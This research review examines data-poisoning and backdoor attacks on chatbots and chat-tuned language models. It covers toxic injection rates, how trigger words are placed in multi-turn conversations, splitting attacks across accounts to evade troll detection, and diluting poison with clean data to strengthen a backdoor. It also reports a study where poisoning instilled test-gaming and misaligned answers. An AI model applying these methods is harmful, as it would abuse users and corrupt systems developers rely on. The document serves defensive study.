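| Injection rate | Tweets, clean inputs | Tweets, toxic inputs | Trained toxic chatbot, clean inputs | Trained toxic chatbot, toxic inputs | Prompted GPT-J, clean inputs | Prompted GPT-J, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 0.00% | 0.64% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 13.78% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.06% | 13.60% |
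| 10% | 0.58% | 27.94% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 1.30% | 17.58% |
| 30% | 1.52% | 38.16% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 1.96% | 31.34% |
| 40% | 1.94% | 42.20% | 35.40% | 66.54% | 2.82% | 34.78% |

With the trained toxic chatbot as the source, the rate on clean inputs rises from 0.12% to 35.40% and the rate on toxic inputs from 9.58% to 66.54%. The rate on toxic inputs increases mostly at the start, and going from 30% to 40% adds only six percentage points. The rate on clean inputs barely changes at first, but the same step adds more than 13 points.

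The make-up of the training pairs suggests why. The simulated benign users were rarely toxic, so nearly every toxic context in the data came from the attacker, and the response was nearly always another insult. This pattern is consistent at any injection rate, so the model needs only enough examples to learn it. The responses to clean contexts conflict, because benign users reply politely while the attacker sends insults. At an injection rate of 1%, clean contexts receive about 120 insults and 59,400 polite replies.

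The same calculation at higher rates gives a benchmark for the results. It assumes that the attacker's turns are all toxic, that everyone else's are clean, and that one in five of the attacker's insults follows a clean context:

| Injection rate | Share of clean contexts followed by an insult in training | Share of clean inputs that drew a toxic reply in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
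| 10% | 2.2% | 3.42% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 21.98% |
| 40% | 11.8% | 35.40% |

At 1%, the chatbot was toxic towards polite users about as rarely as its training data was. At 30% and 40%, it was toxic towards them about three times as often, apparently because it also used some of the abuse it had learned for toxic contexts in clean ones.

The way the chatbot chose its replies may have added to this. When generating the simulated conversations, the researchers had the models write several candidate replies and keep the most probable. If they did the same in the tests, the chatbot could have chosen a predictable insult over a less predictable polite answer. This would also have made the tweets less effective, because a chatbot is unlikely to rate an unrelated outburst as the most probable reply. With tweets as the source, 1.52% of clean inputs drew a toxic reply at an injection rate of 30%, well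 below the 7.9% benchmark.

### Does a fitting insult teach more?

On clean inputs, the trained toxic chatbot was far more effective than the tweets. At an injection rate of 30%, it led to toxic responses 14 times as often, with the same number of poisoned pairs. This is the experiment's best evidence that the choice of words matters as well as the amount of abuse.

On toxic inputs, the tweets worked better than the trained toxic chatbot at injection rates of 1% and 5%, and the chatbot overtook them only at 10%. Prompted GPT-J did worse than the tweets at every rate, even though it was answering the victim's latest message and the tweets were random. This suggests that replies that fit the conversation are not always easier to learn. A model may not need a subtle link to the context to learn to answer abuse with abuse, which would explain why the tweets did well on toxic inputs but poorly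 on clean ones.

The comparison also favours the trained toxic chatbot. Weeks and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier to choose the chatbot's training data, select its messages and judge the victim's replies. A victim trained on those messages could score as more toxic by learning the kind of abuse the classifier detects best, while the classifier might miss some of the abuse another victim learned from tweets. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap on clean inputs, because the classifier detected many toxic replies when the tweet-trained victim answered toxic inputs. Those inputs and the toxic chatbot's training data both came from Reddit, so the chatbot's style of abuse may also have suited the test.

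Another advantage is that the toxic chatbot and DD-BART were both built from BART, so text from one may be especially predictable to the other. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim is built on could not count on this. On BlenderBot, which is not built on BART, prompted GPT-J outperformed the trained toxic chatbot on toxic inputs at every injection rate.

The main result held when the same research group repeated a version of the attack. Cheruvu and colleagues used the original code and data to attack DD-BART with insults reworded to get past a filter. Without any defence, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 13.76% of clean inputs and 54.78% of toxic ones. Weeks and colleagues had found 18.74% and 56.80% for this version at an injection rate of 30%. The rate on clean inputs differed more between the two studies than the rate on toxic inputs.

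### Is 1% enough?

Cheruvu and colleagues summarise the earlier study as showing that poisoning about 1% of the training set is enough to make a chatbot toxic, but this holds only for its replies to people who are already being toxic. At that injection rate, DD-BART gave toxic replies to between 9.58% and 13.78% of toxic inputs, depending on the source of the injected text, compared with 0.64% without an attack. Clean inputs drew at most 6 toxic replies out of 5,000 across all five trials when the injected text came from the trained toxic chatbot, 4 when it came from tweets and 3 when it came from prompted GPT-J.

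Weeks and colleagues make this distinction, saying that clean inputs need a much higher injection rate. They slightly overstate the result for toxic inputs, saying that more than 10% succeed at a 1% injection rate. On DD-BART, this is true for the tweets and GPT-J but not for the trained toxic chatbot, and on BlenderBot it is true for none of the three.

Suppose a polite user receives five replies from a chatbot that the trained toxic chatbot has poisoned, and each reply has the measured chance of being toxic. The user's chance of seeing at least one toxic reply is 0.6% at an injection rate of 1%, 16% at 10%, and 71% at 30%. A toxic reply becomes part of the context, so more are likely to follow. A rude user is much more likely to get toxic replies from the start.

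Even a large amount of toxic training data can fail to affect polite users if it comes with contexts unlike theirs. Cheruvu and colleagues also poisoned a dataset directly, without posing as users, by mixing 12,000 toxic pairs from other collections into 28,000 pairs from PersonaChat, an injection rate of 30%. Their three victim models, one of them based on BART, gave almost no toxic replies to non-toxic contexts. A likely reason is that the toxic pairs came with contexts quite unlike PersonaChat's, so the models could learn from the context when to be toxic. An attacker who talks to the chatbot can place an insult after the same small talk that polite users have with it, so this may be a better way to reach those users than adding ready-made data.

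### The number of messages and accounts

Weeks and colleagues kept every training set at 60,000 pairs, so the number of poisoned pairs and their share of the data always rose together, and we can't tell from the results which of the two matters. If it is the share, a popular chatbot is harder to poison because its many users dilute the attack. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) later showed that one ordinary user could shift a model for everyone through prompts and votes, and that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, though the effect was mostly weaker in open-ended replies.

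The experiments also count conversations without assigning them to accounts. An injection rate of 40% means 9,600 hostile conversations out of 24,000. A developer would soon notice if they all came from one account, so the attacker would need to spread them over many. Weeks and colleagues left out the detection of malicious users because it would have made the experiments much more complicated.

Ju and colleagues had tested that kind of detection a year earlier, on a simpler task. They trained a safety classifier on messages that users had labelled as safe or unsafe, and made half the simulated users trolls. One type of troll sent only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and labelled them all as safe. This resembles an injection attack because dialogue-based learning without a filter treats every user message as a good reply.

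Checking each message separately caught only 12% of these trolls' messages, and most of the messages it flagged came from honest users. Judging users on all their messages together caught 63%, with no false alarms, even though each user had sent only about ten messages. Ten messages make up two conversations in the DD-BART experiments, so an attacker could not avoid this kind of check simply by using each account briefly.

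However, better detection did not lead to a better classifier. After the researchers removed the suspected trolls, the classifier trained on the remaining data had an error rate of 38%, compared with 21% when they removed nobody. The remaining data still included the trolls who had escaped detection. An attacker could also mix polite conversations into each account's history, but would then need more accounts or more messages to reach the same injection rate.

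## Can the toxicity be tied to a chosen word?

Developers will soon notice an indiscriminate attack because the chatbot insults everyone. A backdoor attack is meant to avoid this by tying the toxicity to a trigger. Weeks and colleagues tried this on DD-BART. Each trigger was one of the five rarest complete English words in PersonaChat, including "flexibly" and "manifesto", which few users would say by accident. Someone who knows the word can trigger toxic replies in a public forum. An attacker could also choose a word that a particular group tends to use, so that the chatbot abuses mainly those people.

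### How the trigger gets into the context of an insult

To tie the toxicity to a trigger word, the attacker sends two messages. The first is harmless and contains the trigger at a random position. The chatbot answers it normally, and the attacker then sends an insult. In the resulting context-response pair, the insult is the response and the trigger is two turns back in the context. Putting the trigger and the insult in the same message would not work well, because the chatbot learns to write messages like the user's. It would learn to use the trigger in its own insults instead of responding to the trigger with an insult.

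In each attacked conversation, two of the five user turns contain the trigger and two are toxic. Suppose the chatbot speaks on the odd-numbered turns and the user on the even-numbered ones. The attacker uses the trigger on turns 2 and 6, sends insults on turns 4 and 8, and writes something ordinary on turn 10. With a context of up to three turns, the conversation gives five pairs:

| Response | Context | Notable content of the context | Type of response |
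|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | Turn 1 | None | Harmless |
| Turn 4 | Turns 1–3 | Trigger, in turn 2 | Toxic |
| Turn 6 | Turns 3–5 | Insult, in turn 4 | Harmless |
| Turn 8 | Turns 5–7 | Trigger, in turn 6 | Toxic |
| Turn 10 | Turns 7–9 | Insult, in turn 8 | Harmless |

Only the pairs that end in turns 4 and 8 link the trigger to toxicity. The other three teach the model to stay polite when the trigger is absent, even right after an insult, which should help confine toxic replies to the trigger.

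At an injection rate of 10%, about 2,400 of the 60,000 training pairs have a toxic response, compared with about 6,000 in the indiscriminate attack.

### Results on DD-BART

Weeks and colleagues used two toxic chatbots to write the insults. One was the trained toxic chatbot from the indiscriminate attack. The other was the same model fine-tuned on 30,000 Reddit exchanges instead of 249,000, which made it repeat itself more. They tested each victim on clean inputs, and on clean inputs with a trigger word inserted. These are the average response toxicity rates over five trials:

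| Injection rate | Pairs linking trigger to insult | Varied insults, trigger inputs | Varied insults, clean inputs | Repetitive insults, trigger inputs | Repetitive insults, clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 2% | 48.80% | 0.52% | 68.34% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 4% | 74.82% | 1.30% | 81.56% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 8% | 86.04% | 2.36% | 97.20% | 0.22% |
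| 30% | 12% | 89.62% | 3.28% | 97.02% | 0.30% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different figures for the repetitive insults, but those match BlenderBot's results and seem to be in the wrong column.

At an injection rate of 10%, the indiscriminate attack made DD-BART respond toxically to only 3.42% of clean inputs. The backdoor attack made it respond toxically to 74.82% of trigger inputs, with fewer than half as many toxic pairs. The likely reason, as with toxic contexts in the indiscriminate attack, is that a context containing the rare word is nearly always followed by an insult. At 1%, there are only about 240 such pairs, apparently too few for DD-BART to learn the link.

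When the insults vary, the backdoor is not very well hidden. At an injection rate of 30%, a developer who sent the chatbot 100 clean messages could expect about three toxic replies.

### Why is a classifier easier to backdoor?

Weeks and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to plant in chatbots than in text classifiers. They compare their results with those in *T-Miner*, for which Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) built 240 backdoored classifiers to test a detection method. These classifiers did tasks such as recognising hate speech or fake news. With 10% of the training texts poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label more than 99% of the time on four of the five tasks, and 97.8% of the time on the fifth.

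The comparison exaggerates the gap. Azizi and colleagues chose 10% by raising the injection rate until the attack succeeded almost every time. Their 10% is also a share of individual training texts, whereas poisoning 10% of DD-BART's conversations gives only 4% of its pairs a toxic response. To reach 10% of pairs, an attacker would have to poison 25% of conversations. With varied insults, DD-BART's rates on either side of that 25% were 86% and 90%, so a gap of about ten percentage points remains.

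The rest of the gap may come from what each model has to learn. A classifier chooses from a few labels, and every poisoned text has the same wrong label, whereas a chatbot has to compose a whole reply and its poisoned examples contain many different insults. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) calls this the "one-to-many" nature of dialogue, meaning that a single message has many acceptable replies.

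A backdoor with a single fixed reply is easier to plant. In *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, Chen, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DialoGPT on DailyDialog, the dataset behind DD-BART. They poisoned 2% of the dataset so that interjections such as "haha" would make the chatbot recommend a spam link. The attack succeeded 97.4% of the time on average with the trigger in one message, and 99.5% with the trigger in each of the user's messages. These rates suggest that conversation itself is not the main obstacle. However, the attacker in this study edits the dataset directly, and a test counted as a success if any of the chatbot's replies in a conversation contained the link.

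### Repetitive or varied insults

The two toxic chatbots used against DD-BART can be compared more closely because the victim and attack method are the same. At an injection rate of 5%, the repetitive insults produced a toxicity rate of 68% on trigger inputs, compared with 49% for the varied insults. At 10%, the gap was smaller than the variation between trials. At 30%, the repetitive insults produced more toxicity than the varied ones on trigger inputs and less than a tenth as much on clean inputs. On BlenderBot, only the repetitive insults produced a working backdoor.

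Training raises the probability of particular tokens in a particular context. If the insults share phrases, many poisoned pairs raise the probability of the same phrases, whereas if the insults are all different, the increase is divided among many phrases. Suppose that after the trigger, a model gives insults a total probability of 60%. If three stock insults have 20% each, one of them is probably the most likely reply, but if thousands of insults share the 60%, a common polite reply may be more probable than any one of them. A chatbot that generates several candidates and sends the most probable would then often reply politely.

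Repetition also makes the insults easier to find with a search for duplicates. To measure this risk, Weeks and colleagues compared random pairs of injected insults and recorded the longest stretch of text they shared. The stretches were generally longer for the repetitive chatbot. The researchers did not test whether a search for duplicates would have caught its insults. An attacker who varies the insults avoids detection by that search, but needs more poisoned conversations and leaves the chatbot more likely to insult people who never used the trigger.

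### Triggers in chat-tuned language models

Researchers have since planted backdoors in language models already trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Many of these attacks use trigger conditions that cannot be identified from any single message.

*Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) used topics as triggers. In one version, Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, was meant to answer a harmful question about drugs only if the user had asked about robbery earlier. In another, it was meant to answer a harmful question about robbery only after an innocent conversation about banks. About 2,000 of the 24,000 training conversations were poisoned. The attacks succeeded in 94% and 93% of test conversations, compared with 12% and 3% for a model trained only on the clean conversations. When just one of the topics came up, or neither did, the backdoored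 model refused at least 96% of harmful questions. Further training on 20,000 clean conversations reduced the success rates only to 72% and 71%. The "toxic" replies in this study are answers to dangerous questions rather than insults to the user, which are a different kind of harm.

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, split a trigger into two nonsense tokens and put them in separate user messages. The pair was meant to produce one fixed sentence refusing to help. With 5% of the data poisoned, Mistral-7B gave this refusal 99% of the time when both tokens were present, and about 3% of the time or less when only one was. Llama-3-8B was less precise, giving the refusal 75% of the time with both tokens, about 38% with either one alone, and 36% with neither. Because the target was a single fixed sentence, the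 results give little evidence about whether a model would learn varied abuse equally well.

Tong and colleagues also tested Mistral with altered versions of the two-token trigger. Swapping the tokens still set off the backdoor 70% of the time at the same poisoning rate. Using the first token twice worked only 19% of the time, but 74% when 20% of the data was poisoned. At the higher rate, the model seems partly to have learned to count strange tokens instead of recognising the specific pair.

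The trigger can also be a word in the chatbot's own reply. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, trained four chat models to answer harmful requests if they had used the word "dormant" earlier in the conversation. The attacker doesn't have to type the word, but first asks an innocent question that is likely to produce it, such as one about volcanoes. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded in 84% to 100% of the conversations in which the model said "dormant". The models said it in 22% to 60% of attempts, which lowered the success rate over all attempts to between 22% and 56%.

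*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the conversation reaches a chosen turn, whatever the user has written, so it needs no trigger word.

Most of these attackers edit existing conversations, which can leave traces. According to *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), a malicious reply swapped into a conversation can clash with the turns before and after it, so the attacker has to rewrite it to fit both. An attacker who targets dialogue-based learning does not have to fit the insult to later turns, because the chatbot responds to it as it arrives.

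### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

These attackers often add clean examples. Tong and colleagues included conversations where only one of the two tokens appeared and the answer was normal, and Hao and colleagues included ones where only one of the topics appeared and the answer was safe. Zhang, Guan and colleagues matched each poisoned conversation with a version that lacked the word and ended in a refusal. Such examples are meant to stop the backdoor from activating at the wrong time, but they may also help it form.

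In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned data that had little or no effect until they diluted it. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers, but a model can pick up a trait from the output of a copy of itself even when the text has no visible connection with the trait.

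A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these 5,000 examples never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 number lists for other users, written without the German instruction, it answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German and none from anyone else. Training longer on the poisoned lists did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time. The clean data also had to be similar to the poisoned lists. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared.

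The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for a task under an instruction to care only about passing. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks. Under an ordinary instruction it was 4.5%, so a routine safety test would probably have missed the change.

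Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data shows the model which feature matters. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model could connect German with either. They expect training to favour the task, because it takes up most of the text and a smaller adjustment is enough. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when the user gives the name is

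$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* represents the resistance to linking the trait with the task, and *c* represents the resistance to linking it with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), *L* ≈ 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (*q* = 1) raises it to 0.76, while the same amount of unrelated data (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The formula doesn't cover every case, since another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

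Clarke and colleagues did not test toxic conversations, but dialogue-based learning meets the same conditions, because benign users supply many pairs that resemble the attacker's but lack the trigger. A developer who trained a test model on only a suspicious batch of conversations might therefore see no backdoor, even if training on the full dataset would create one. Having many benign users might not protect a chatbot either, although this has limits. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait, and extreme dilution weakened the effect again.

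## Which chatbots do researchers attack, and why those?

Researchers have tried these attacks mainly on small chatbots that anyone can download. This is largely because testing an injection attack requires retraining the chatbot, and outsiders couldn't retrain the best-known commercial ones when this work began. Many query-time attacks need only the chatbot's replies, so they can be tried on any chatbot that answers messages.

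The table lists the victim models in the main studies, along with each model's size in parameters and the data it was trained on before the attack.

| Study | Year | Victim model | Design and size | Training data | Access the attack needs | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Glass | 2018 | Chatbots they trained themselves | Recurrent encoder-decoder | Support chats, phone calls or film subtitles | Parameters | To see whether chatbots trained on friendly conversation could be abusive |
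| Si and colleagues | 2022 | BlenderBot (small) | Encoder-decoder, 90 million | Reddit, then curated conversations | Replies | Easy to obtain; smaller than TwitterBot |
| | | TwitterBot | Encoder-decoder, over 700 million | Reddit, then Twitter | Replies | Easy to obtain; larger than BlenderBot (small) |
| | | BlenderBot (medium, large) | Encoder-decoder, 360 million and 2.7 billion | As for the small version | Replies | To try the attack on new models of different sizes |
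| | | DialoGPT (medium) | Decoder-only, about 345 million | GPT-2's training text, then Reddit | Replies | Widely used in earlier work; different design and data |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | DialoGPT (medium, large) | Decoder-only, 345 and 762 million | As above | Replies | Medium: same model as the attacker. Large: popular and used in earlier work |
| | | BlenderBot (small, large) | Encoder-decoder, 90 million and 2.7 billion | As above | Replies | Popular and used in earlier work |
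| Weeks and colleagues | 2023 | DD-BART | Encoder-decoder, 140 million | General text, then DailyDialog | User accounts on a chatbot that retrains on its conversations | Typical of chatbots made by fine-tuning |
| | | BlenderBot (medium) | Encoder-decoder, 400 million | As above | As for DD-BART | Typical of high-quality industry chatbots |
| Cheruvu and colleagues | 2026 | BART, BlenderBot (medium) | Encoder-decoder, 140 and 400 million | General text; as above | A way to add examples to the fine-tuning data | To test a defence on different kinds of model |
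| | | LLaMA-2-Chat | Decoder-only, 7 billion | General text, then instructions and safety training | As for BART | As for BART; more widely used |

### The victims in detail

He and Glass trained their own victim models. This gave them access to the parameters, which their search needed, and let them compare chatbots trained on different kinds of conversation. Their models were recurrent, whereas all the later victim models in the table are transformers, which can relate words in a text directly to one another, however far apart they are.

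BlenderBot, which Facebook AI released in 2020, appears in all four of the later studies. Its developers pretrained it on Reddit discussions and fine-tuned it on conversations chosen to teach personality, knowledge and empathy. According to Weeks and colleagues, people found it more engaging and human than earlier chatbots such as Google's Meena. The largest version has about 9 billion parameters, but none of these studies attacked a version with more than 2.7 billion.

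The medium BlenderBot is a distilled model, meaning it was trained to imitate a larger one. Si and colleagues give its size as 360 million parameters, while the other studies give about 400 million. The descriptions otherwise match, so all four studies probably used the same model. If so, it is the only victim they share, though Chen and colleagues used it only in preliminary tests and to test a defence.

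TwitterBot has the same design as BlenderBot but more layers. Si and colleagues compared it with the small BlenderBot to see how toxicity differs between small and large models. The pair is poorly suited to this because the two chatbots also learned from different conversations, so a difference in toxicity could come from size, the Twitter training data, or both.

Si and colleagues used the medium version of DialoGPT but gave no parameter count. They described it as similar in size to the large BlenderBot in one place and to the medium BlenderBot in another. The second description is right, because Chen and colleagues put the medium DialoGPT at about 345 million parameters, roughly an eighth of the large BlenderBot's 2.7 billion.

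The two victims based on BART had different training before the attack. Weeks and colleagues had already trained DD-BART to be a polite chatbot, with 15 passes through the DailyDialog data. In their main experiments, Cheruvu and colleagues started with BART itself, a language model with no training in conversation, so their victim learned to converse from the poisoned data.

LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, is the only victim in the table whose developers trained it to refuse harmful requests. According to Cheruvu and colleagues, Meta first trained the model on hostile prompts paired with safe answers, then trained it further using a reward model that scores answers for safety. Meta also instructed the model to write safe answers, and trained it to give those answers without the instruction.

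Cheruvu and colleagues updated every parameter of BART and BlenderBot. Doing the same for LLaMA-2-Chat would have taken a lot of compute, so they used QLoRA, which compresses the original parameters, leaves them fixed, and trains a small set of additional ones. LLaMA-2-Chat therefore differs from the other two victim models in fine-tuning method as well as design, size and safety training.

### What "sequence-to-sequence" means

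Si and colleagues say that the chatbots they study follow a standard sequence-to-sequence design, but DialoGPT is a decoder-only model. They say elsewhere in the paper that GPT-2 has only a decoder and that DialoGPT is based on it.

The slip may have arisen because the term can refer either to the task of turning one text into another or to the encoder-decoder architecture. Every chatbot performs the task, since it turns a context into a reply, but only some use that architecture.

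The word "autoregressive" is similarly confusing. Cheruvu and colleagues use it to distinguish LLaMA-2-Chat from BART and BlenderBot, which they label "Seq2Seq". But BART and BlenderBot are also autoregressive, because their decoders predict each token from the ones before it. "Decoder-only" for LLaMA-2-Chat and "encoder-decoder" for the other two would be clearer.

Si and colleagues built ToxicBuddy from posts that had worked on TwitterBot, an encoder-decoder model, and then used it against DialoGPT. Readers who take the mistaken label literally would miss that this tested the attack on a different architecture, and so would think the test less informative than it was.

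DialoGPT gave toxic replies to non-toxic messages more often than the medium BlenderBot did. Si and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, since the two models are similar in size. But their architectures also differ, which may have contributed.

### What researchers need for each kind of attack

The attacks by Si and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues needed only a chatbot's replies, so in principle they could have targeted a commercial chatbot. But Si and colleagues collected millions of replies before training ToxicBuddy, and they expected a commercial provider to limit how many messages one person could send. A downloaded chatbot has no such limit. Later query-time studies needed fewer replies and included commercial models, such as GPT-5-mini in Guo, Xu and Ritter's study.

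Attacks that use the victim's parameters limit the choice of chatbot more. Si and colleagues compared ToxicBuddy with one such attack, by Mehrabi and colleagues. They could run that attack on the medium BlenderBot and DialoGPT, but running it on the large BlenderBot required more GPU memory than they had.

For an injection attack, the researcher needs more access than the attacker does, because the researcher also has to retrain the chatbot as a developer would. If researchers instead attacked a live product and waited for the company to retrain it, they would expose real users to abuse and wouldn't know what else had gone into the training data. Weeks and colleagues worked entirely in the laboratory and did not release their toxic models.

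Their need to retrain the victim ruled out most of the famous chatbots of the time. They list these exclusions:

- **Not available for retraining:** Google's Meena and LaMDA, DeepMind's Sparrow, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT.
- **Too expensive to retrain:** versions of BlenderBot larger than the medium one.
- **Failed when retrained:** DialoGPT, which produced nonsense.

Limited computing power also affected the remaining victims. Weeks and colleagues' GPUs did not have enough memory to run the medium BlenderBot alongside the model that simulated DD-BART's benign users, so BlenderBot talked to a copy of itself instead. The two victims therefore learned from different simulated users, which makes them harder to compare.

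Some commercial models have since become easier to retrain. Cheruvu and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers train a model on their own data without having access to its parameters. None of the four later studies in the table used such a service to poison a model. A researcher who did would be subject to the provider's rules, and the provider could reject toxic training data.

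### Could DialoGPT have been a victim?

Weeks and colleagues left out DialoGPT, so they had no decoder-only victim model. They say that its developers had not documented its training, and that their own attempt to retrain it on simulated conversations did not converge on a usable model.

In a paper published the same year, Chen and colleagues successfully fine-tuned the medium DialoGPT to create their attacker, ToxicChat. They trained it for three passes through the data. Their learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was 0.0001. They also tried 0.001, which generally gave the worst results, and 0.00005. Weeks and colleagues used much lower rates for their own victims, 0.000001 for DD-BART and 0.000007 for BlenderBot, but they do not say what they tried on DialoGPT, so the learning rate may or may not explain the failure.

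An attacking chatbot also has to meet a lower standard than a victim. Chen and colleagues judged ToxicChat by the toxic replies it drew and by how toxic and repetitive the conversations were, but they did not measure whether its messages made sense. Its training conversations were made of unrelated comments, so it could have been fairly incoherent and still have succeeded. A victim has to converse normally after retraining, or the developer will notice a problem.

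The 2024 backdoor study by Chen, Ivanov and colleagues is more relevant because they successfully fine-tuned a DialoGPT victim model on ordinary conversations. The problem probably lay in Weeks and colleagues' training set-up rather than in DialoGPT or decoder-only models in general.

### Who uses chatbots like these?

Weeks and colleagues chose DD-BART to represent chatbots made by fine-tuning an existing language model on conversations. It is a reasonable example of the method. They counted more than 2,100 user-uploaded chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and say that many were made this way. Developers still customise models by fine-tuning them, as Cheruvu and colleagues describe in 2026.

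DD-BART is a much less convincing example of a current model. The largest model in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, the 2025 query-time study, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 4,800 times as many as DD-BART. DD-BART was also not trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

Weeks and colleagues chose BlenderBot to represent the chatbots that companies build with extensive resources. But they used the smallest of the three sizes they list, because the larger ones cost too much to retrain. By the time they published in December 2023, ChatGPT had been available for a year, and BlenderBot was no longer a good example of what a large company could build.

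Chen and colleagues say they chose their victim models partly because these were the most popular open-source chatbots on Hugging Face. Popularity there reflects what developers and researchers download more than what the public uses. Their other reason was that earlier studies had used the same models. Reusing models makes results easier to compare, but much of the early evidence comes from just two families, BlenderBot and DialoGPT.

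These families also share a source of training data, since all five of Si and colleagues' victim models were pretrained or fine-tuned on Reddit. If some of their abusive behavior comes from Reddit, testing more of these chatbots would not show how a chatbot trained mostly on other text behaves.

Of the victims in the table, LLaMA-2-Chat most resembles the assistants people use in 2026, which are typically decoder-only and trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Cheruvu and colleagues call it more widely used than BART and BlenderBot, but those two are not widely used as chatbots. LLaMA-2-Chat was about three years old when their paper appeared. They had access to newer models, since they compared their defence with one that relied on a LLaMA-3-generation safety model.

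Some backdoor studies use newer models, such as Qwen3-8B, but most of these studies train the models to do something other than insult users.

### The case for small, downloadable models

Small models let researchers run many more experiments. Weeks and colleagues tested five combinations of attack and toxic text at six injection rates, on two victims, with five trials of each. They had to retrain 300 models, plus 10 without an attack, before they tested any defences. Generating the conversations for BlenderBot alone took 76 hours on two GPUs.

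The same experiments would have been slow with a larger victim model. Cheruvu and colleagues needed 1.22 hours on two more powerful GPUs to fine-tune LLaMA-2-Chat for three passes through 22,000 pairs. Weeks and colleagues' trials each used 60,000 pairs and six passes. If training time grows in proportion to the data, 310 runs of that size would take about 12 weeks on Cheruvu and colleagues' hardware, not counting the time to generate conversations or test the results. Cheruvu and colleagues ran fewer attacks, with one injection rate for each category of toxicity and three trials.

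Control over training also makes the results easier to interpret. Weeks and colleagues could attribute DD-BART's insults to the poisoned data because they had retrained the model with and without an attacker while keeping everything else the same. The company behind a commercial chatbot might change the model, its training data or its filters between two tests without telling anyone.

A downloaded model also stays available and unchanged, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later. Cheruvu and colleagues did this with DD-BART in a paper published two and a half years after the first. They could have repeated an experiment on the 2023 version of ChatGPT only if OpenAI had kept that version running.

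## Do results carry over from one chatbot design to another?

Researchers have made both encoder-decoder and decoder-only chatbots give toxic replies. Attacks carry over from one chatbot to another fairly often, and can do so even if the two differ in how vulnerable they are. Success rates differ widely between chatbots, but rankings of designs by vulnerability change with the messages, the insults and the toxicity classifier used. The usual explanations for these rankings are mostly untested, and may be wrong even if a ranking is correct.

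### ToxicBuddy on unfamiliar chatbots

Si and colleagues built one version of ToxicBuddy from posts that had worked on TwitterBot. They then sent its messages to three chatbots that had played no part in building it, and tried messages from other sources for comparison:

| Messages | Classifier | BlenderBot (medium) | BlenderBot (large) | DialoGPT (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBuddy | Perspective API | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
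| ToxicBuddy, trained on the 25 best clusters | Perspective API | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.43% |
| ToxicBuddy, with common openings | Perspective API | 3.97% | 9.90% | 10.70% |
| Messages people wrote to bait a chatbot | Perspective API | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |
| Toxic unfinished sentences | Perspective API | 1.73% | 5.33% | 1.10% |
| Polite conversation | Perspective API | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |
| ToxicBuddy | Dialogue safety classifier | 2.90% | 5.80% | 3.70% |

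The figures are non-toxic-to-toxic rates, except in two rows. The row for toxic unfinished sentences gives the share that received a toxic reply, and the last row gives the share of all replies that a second classifier, designed for dialogue, labeled unsafe.

ToxicBuddy's rate was 23.47% on TwitterBot, so it lost 65% to 86% of its effect on the new chatbots, but it still did far better than polite conversation. TwitterBot is an encoder-decoder model and DialoGPT is decoder-only, so the messages also worked across the two designs.

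The two changes that had made ToxicBuddy more effective on TwitterBot also raised the Perspective API figures on all three new chatbots. On DialoGPT, however, the share of replies that the dialogue safety classifier labelled unsafe fell slightly, from 3.70% to 3.63% with the best clusters and to 3.27% with the common openings.

The comparison omits the original 4chan posts, which had worked better than ToxicBuddy's imitations on the small BlenderBot. Without them, we can't tell whether ToxicBuddy had learned something about chatbots in general or whether 4chan-style questions about politics and ethnicity would have worked just as well. The difference might not matter to an attacker, but it affects how much credit the method deserves.

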